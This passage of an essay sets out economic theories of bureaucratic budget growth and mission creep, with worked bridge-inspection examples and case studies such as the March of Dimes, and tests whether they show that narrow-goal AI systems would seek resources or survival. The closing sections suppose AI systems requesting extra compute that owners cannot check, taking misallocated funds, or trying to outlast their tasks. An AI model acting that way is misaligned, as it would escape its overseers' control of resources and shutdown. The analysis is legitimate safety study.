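The code also covers only Microsoft's own models, not others that the company uses or hosts. It applies to MAI-Code-1.1-Flash, a Microsoft model built into the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, but not to Copilot as a whole. If a customer switches to another company's model in the same product, the code no longer applies, even though the tools can stay the same. A list of approved actions that the product itself enforces would still apply to the new model.

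## Government agencies with narrow mandates and growing budgets

Legislatures restrict a government agency through its budget, a mandate that defines its job, and legal powers that determine what it may do to get the job done. Many agencies grow anyway, and some organisations carry on after finishing their original job. If narrow mandates and open means explain this growth and persistence, that would be evidence that AI systems with narrow goals will also seek resources and survival.

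The best-known theory of why agencies grow too large assumes that senior officials try to maximise their agency's total budget. Niskanen, an American economist, proposed it in *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy* (1968) and developed it in a 1971 book, *Bureaucracy and Representative Government*. Officials may want a higher salary, a better reputation, more power, favours to hand out, an agency that is easy to run, or the chance to change things. Niskanen argued that a larger budget helps with all of these, so even an official who cares little about money and a lot about the public interest will try to get one. This is a version of instrumental convergence that applies to officials instead of machines.

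### An all-or-nothing offer

Suppose an agency inspects bridges. The most that the legislature would pay for Q inspections, in thousands of dollars, is

B = 100Q − Q²

Each extra inspection is worth less than the one before, perhaps because inspectors start with the riskiest bridges. Every inspection costs 60, so the total cost is 60Q. The public gains most when the difference between value and cost is largest:

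(100Q − Q²) − 60Q = 40Q − Q², which is highest at Q = 20

The head of the agency wants the largest budget instead. The legislature would pay most for 50 inspections, but they would cost more than it would pay. The agency can therefore go only as far as the point where the budget just covers the cost:

100Q − Q² = 60Q, so Q = 40

| Inspections | Most the legislature would pay | Cost | Difference |
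|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,600 | 1,200 | 400 |
| 30 | 2,100 | 1,800 | 300 |
| 40 | 2,400 | 2,400 | 0 |
| 50 | 2,500 | 3,000 | −500 |

The agency does twice as many inspections as it should. The last 20 cost 1,200 and are worth only 800, even though the agency doesn't waste money on any single inspection. If each inspection cost 40 instead of 60, the agency could afford 50 inspections, the number that brings the largest budget, and would have 500 left over for things like unnecessary staff.

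This result depends on the agency knowing how much the legislature would pay for any number of inspections, while the legislature doesn't know what they cost. It also depends on the agency being able to make a single all-or-nothing offer of output and budget. The legislature accepts 40 inspections for 2,400 because that is no worse than having none.

Miller and Moe (1983), in *Bureaucrats, Legislators, and the Size of Government*, thought it odd that the legislature would reveal everything it was willing to pay and then let the agency choose. According to The Monkey Cage's *The synergy of practice and theory* (2013), Niskanen began his book by assuming passive legislators and later allowed them to pursue their own interests. He argued that the committees overseeing an agency tend to want more of its services than the full legislature does. Miller and Moe pointed out that budgeting research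 had found appropriations committees to be frugal.

In their own model, the legislature pays a fixed price per unit and decides how many units to buy. At a price of 60, it orders 20 inspections, because the next one would be worth less than 60, and the budget is 1,200. If the agency exaggerates and claims that inspections cost 70 each, the legislature orders only 15 and the budget falls to 1,050.

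The head of the agency has the same goal in both models. Removing the all-or-nothing offer cuts output from 40 to 20 and halves the budget, which supports the view that the available means matter. But the agency's means were not very open even with that offer. It only inspects bridges, and it doesn't need a clever plan to get money because asking for it is one of the few things it can do. A closed list of actions therefore offers little protection against resource-seeking if one of the actions is a budget request that nobody can check.

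Conybeare (1984) notes in *Bureaucracy, Monopoly, and Competition* that the model predicts how large a budget will be, not that the budget will keep rising. Continued growth requires a change in something else, such as public demand or the agency's bargaining power.

### What officials want

The economists Jean-Luc Migué and Gérard Bélanger suggested in 1974 that officials care about their discretionary budget, the money left after covering the minimum cost of the work. A bridge agency head with this goal, making the same all-or-nothing offer, would choose 20 inspections and a budget of 1,600, which leaves 400 to spend on making the agency more comfortable. The public gets the right number of inspections but pays too much for them. Changing the goal removes the overproduction, even though the agency can still make the same offer.

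In *Bureaucrats, Budgets and the Growth of the State* (1985), the political scientist Patrick Dunleavy distinguished an agency's bureau budget, which it controls directly, from its programme budget, which also includes money it passes on to others. If a ministry hands an extra £1 billion to local councils, its programme budget rises by £1 billion, but its senior officials may gain little besides more paperwork. Dunleavy proposed an alternative theory, *bureau-shaping*, in which senior officials want interesting, high-status work close to ministers, and so may gladly give up a large budget if the routine work goes with it.

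Marsh, Smith and Richards (2000) tested this theory in *Bureaucrats, Politicians and Reform in Whitehall*, using interviews with 77 current and retired British officials. From 1988, the government had moved much of its routine work into separate agencies, a change that bureau-shaping officials should have wanted. Marsh and colleagues thought the theory was better than budget maximisation but still flawed, because politicians had driven the change, some officials enjoyed management, and senior officials ended up doing more of it. Shaw (2004) tested the theory on reforms in New Zealand and found that it explained some officials' motives but did not account for how varied those motives were or for the influence of ministers.

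Direct tests have mostly found evidence against budget maximisation. In 1991, André Blais and Stéphane Dion published *The Budget-Maximizing Bureaucrat*, a collection that examined officials' votes and beliefs, the actions of public-sector unions, and budget outcomes. One chapter, Kiewiet's *Bureaucrats and Budgetary Outcomes* (1991), cites an estimate that rising public demand explains only about half of the growth in the public sector. Ambitious officials could explain some of the rest, but so could legislators, lobbyists or errors in the estimate.

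Conybeare describes a more specific test. A budget-maximising agency should never produce so much that producing less would get it a larger budget. Yet in a survey of 19 estimates, 13 suggested that agencies were producing that much. Most of the estimates came from local government, where the people who set budgets may have more information and power than those who set national budgets.

Officials' own opinions don't fit the theory well either. Dolan's *The Budget-Minimizing Bureaucrat?* (2002) compared senior US federal officials with the public, using surveys and interviews from 1996 and 1997. Government Executive (2002) reports that the officials generally wanted less government spending than the public did and didn't favour their own agencies' programmes. Career officials at the health department, for example, wanted less spending on health care and AIDS research than the public did.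 This evidence is weaker than it seems, because an official can want less than the public and still want more than Congress provides. Officials may also answer a survey more responsibly than they answer a budget committee.

Nobody has a reliable figure for how often officials seek larger budgets. Burke (2006), in *Altruism, accountability, and transparency*, concludes that most tests have found limited support for Niskanen's theory. Larger budgets are probably one common aim among several, and seldom the overriding one. Another is to stay out of trouble. Cicero Institute's *Squawking & Capture* discusses the economist Clare Leaver's hypothesis that officials who worry about their careers distort decisions to avoid public criticism. This could make them cautious rather than eager to expand.

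Elected leaders also have their own aims. In the podcast *Who now directs spending*, Grossmann (2025) discusses Kevin Angell's research comparing what Congress approved with what US agencies spent over several decades. Presidents have long moved spending towards their own preferences, partly by not spending money they never asked for. An agency can therefore spend less than it is allowed to, whatever its staff want.

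In *Пересмотр* (the Russian translation of a later reassessment), Niskanen (1996) called the general approach of his book clearly incomplete. His theory remains influential, though. A 2026 Cato Institute article still explains that officials try to expand an agency's mission and size because this is likely to improve their pay, prestige and careers.

### After the polio vaccine

The March of Dimes, a charity rather than a government agency, is one of the clearest cases of an organisation finishing its job. President Franklin Roosevelt founded it in 1938, as the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, to fight polio. Its annual budget rose from $3 million in 1940 to more than $50 million in 1953, according to Philanthropy Roundtable's *Eradicating Polio*. In 1955, a field trial showed that a vaccine developed with its money was safe and effective.

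The foundation's leaders had expected this. *Marching to a Different Mission* (Baghdady and Maddock, 2008) describes a lunch in 1951 at which its president, Basil O'Connor, compared himself to the head of General Motors and said "my automobile is going to be declared obsolete". He recruited Melvin Glasser to worry about the foundation's future. Glasser commissioned surveys of the public and of volunteers, then drew up 28 criteria for a new mission. One was that the health problem should threaten people of every class and region, which would suit the foundation's practice of raising small gifts from millions of people.

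According to an oral history at Columbia University, O'Connor called mental health the greatest single problem facing Americans on the day of the vaccine announcement, and said the foundation was considering it. Baghdady and Maddock explain that the foundation's leaders later decided against it because they expected the stigma around mental illness to make fundraising difficult and had little idea what volunteers could usefully do. The leaders preferred arthritis and birth defects, partly because the foundation could apply the experience it already had with viruses and rehabilitation.

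The new mission that the March of Dimes announced in 1958 nearly ruined it. Donations had started falling after the vaccine succeeded, and they fell for ten years. By 1959, local chapters in half the states were insolvent, and many volunteers left. Donations recovered only in 1965, after the foundation had given up arthritis to concentrate on birth defects. The foundation outlived its original purpose, but its annual revenue stayed roughly the same after inflation, at $35 million in 1958 and about $244 million half a century later.

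A machine whose only goal was to end polio might have gone on checking for new cases for ever, because it could never be sure there were none, but it would have had no reason to take up birth defects. Omohundro expected such machines to protect their goals from change and to be flexible about means. O'Connor and his colleagues instead kept the fundraising campaigns, the volunteers and the research programme, and changed the goal from polio to birth defects.

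### New jobs and listed powers

The Rural Electrification Administration is a similar case within government. Roosevelt created it in 1935 to lend money for power lines in the countryside, when only about one American farm in ten had electricity. Congress added rural telephones to the agency's job in 1949. By the mid-1950s, more than nine farms in ten had electricity. In 1994, Congress replaced the agency with the Rural Utilities Service, which also finances water systems and has since moved into broadband.

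This is mission creep, the gradual spread of an organisation into jobs beyond its original one. But the agency didn't need open means to expand, because it went on doing much the same thing, lending money on good terms to people who were building rural networks. Each major new job required a new law, which Congress passed. A list of legal powers can stop an agency from expanding on its own, but the legislature can still add to the list.

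English local councils show how a strict list of permitted activities can affect an organisation that looks for money elsewhere. In the 1980s, a council could do only what an Act of Parliament allowed, plus anything that helped it carry out its listed functions. The London borough of Hammersmith and Fulham began trading interest-rate swaps. In these contracts, two parties exchange interest payments on a nominal sum, so that one gains if rates fall and the other if they rise. The council's deals covered nominal sums of about £6 billion, many times what it had borrowed.

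In 1991, the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, ruled that councils had no power to make such deals and that the contracts were void. Councils could do whatever helped with a listed function, but the court held that this permission didn't cover them. Councils could still physically sign such contracts after the ruling, but no bank would knowingly sign one that it couldn't enforce. The council had been trading for about five years before anyone stopped it, so a list that courts enforce afterwards is much weaker protection than a program that blocks an AI system's action before it happens.

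In 2011, Parliament gave English councils a general power to do almost anything an individual may do. Over the following decade, several councils borrowed heavily to invest in commercial property. This is an imperfect test of whether giving an agency wider means, with the same ends, leads it to seek more resources. Central government was cutting the councils' funding at the time, which gave them more reason to look for income, and older powers already covered much of the borrowing and investment.

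Niskanen thought that if legislators stop agencies from taking on new kinds of work, each agency faces less competition for its existing work, becomes less efficient and ends up with a larger budget. He preferred to let agencies compete to produce one another's services, which would give each of them more freedom of action. An agency's range of activities and the size of its budget are therefore separate problems, and restricting its activities can increase its budget.

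### The goals that people bring to work

The polio foundation's mandate explains much of its growth before 1955, since there were many patients to treat and no vaccine. But the foundation took up arthritis because O'Connor thought it would be wrong to disband such a capable organisation when so many health problems remained, and because the volunteers wanted something useful to do. The mandate doesn't explain that decision, and neither does freedom of means, since being able to run a national fundraising campaign doesn't give an organisation a reason to do so.

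Officials also have salaries, careers and political convictions that are not part of their agency's mandate. Someone 20 years from retirement has a reason to keep an agency open even if its job will be finished next year. Such personal aims are broad and long-lasting, and Niskanen used them to explain why officials want larger budgets. A machine with a single goal would not have them, so agencies that grow or outlive their purpose are poor evidence that a narrow goal and open means are enough to make a machine seek resources or survival.

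Officials' wider aims can also lead them to support closing their own agency. The US Civil Aeronautics Board had a narrow mandate to regulate airline routes and fares. Alfred Kahn, an economist who became its chairman in 1977, believed that competition would serve passengers better, and he campaigned for the law that led to the board's abolition in 1985.

Aims that match the mandate also seem to help with ordinary spending. *Use It or Lose It* (Khalil, Kim and Lawarree, 2019) presents a mathematical model of officials who must return any money they haven't spent. The officials can instead go on a spending spree and drift towards their own purposes, but they drift less when they are well matched to the agency's mission.

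The analogy partly holds. During the Obama administration, it emerged that the National Weather Service had illegally moved money between accounts to cover shortfalls in its basic forecasting. This could happen without anyone wanting a larger agency, because the service had a narrow job, too little money for it, and staff who could reach funds that Congress had set aside for something else. An AI system whose only goal was forecasting would have had the same reason to take the money.

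Niskanen's bargaining problem could also apply to AI services with budgets. If a system requests more computing power and only the system has information about how much the work needs, its owners are in the same position as the legislature in the bridge example. They could use Miller and Moe's solution and pay a fixed amount for each piece of work.

The comparison with officials would be closer if training gave AI systems aims that carried over from one task to the next. An AI system might then try to outlast its task for the same sort of reason that an official does, but the cause would be a broad goal rather than a narrow one.
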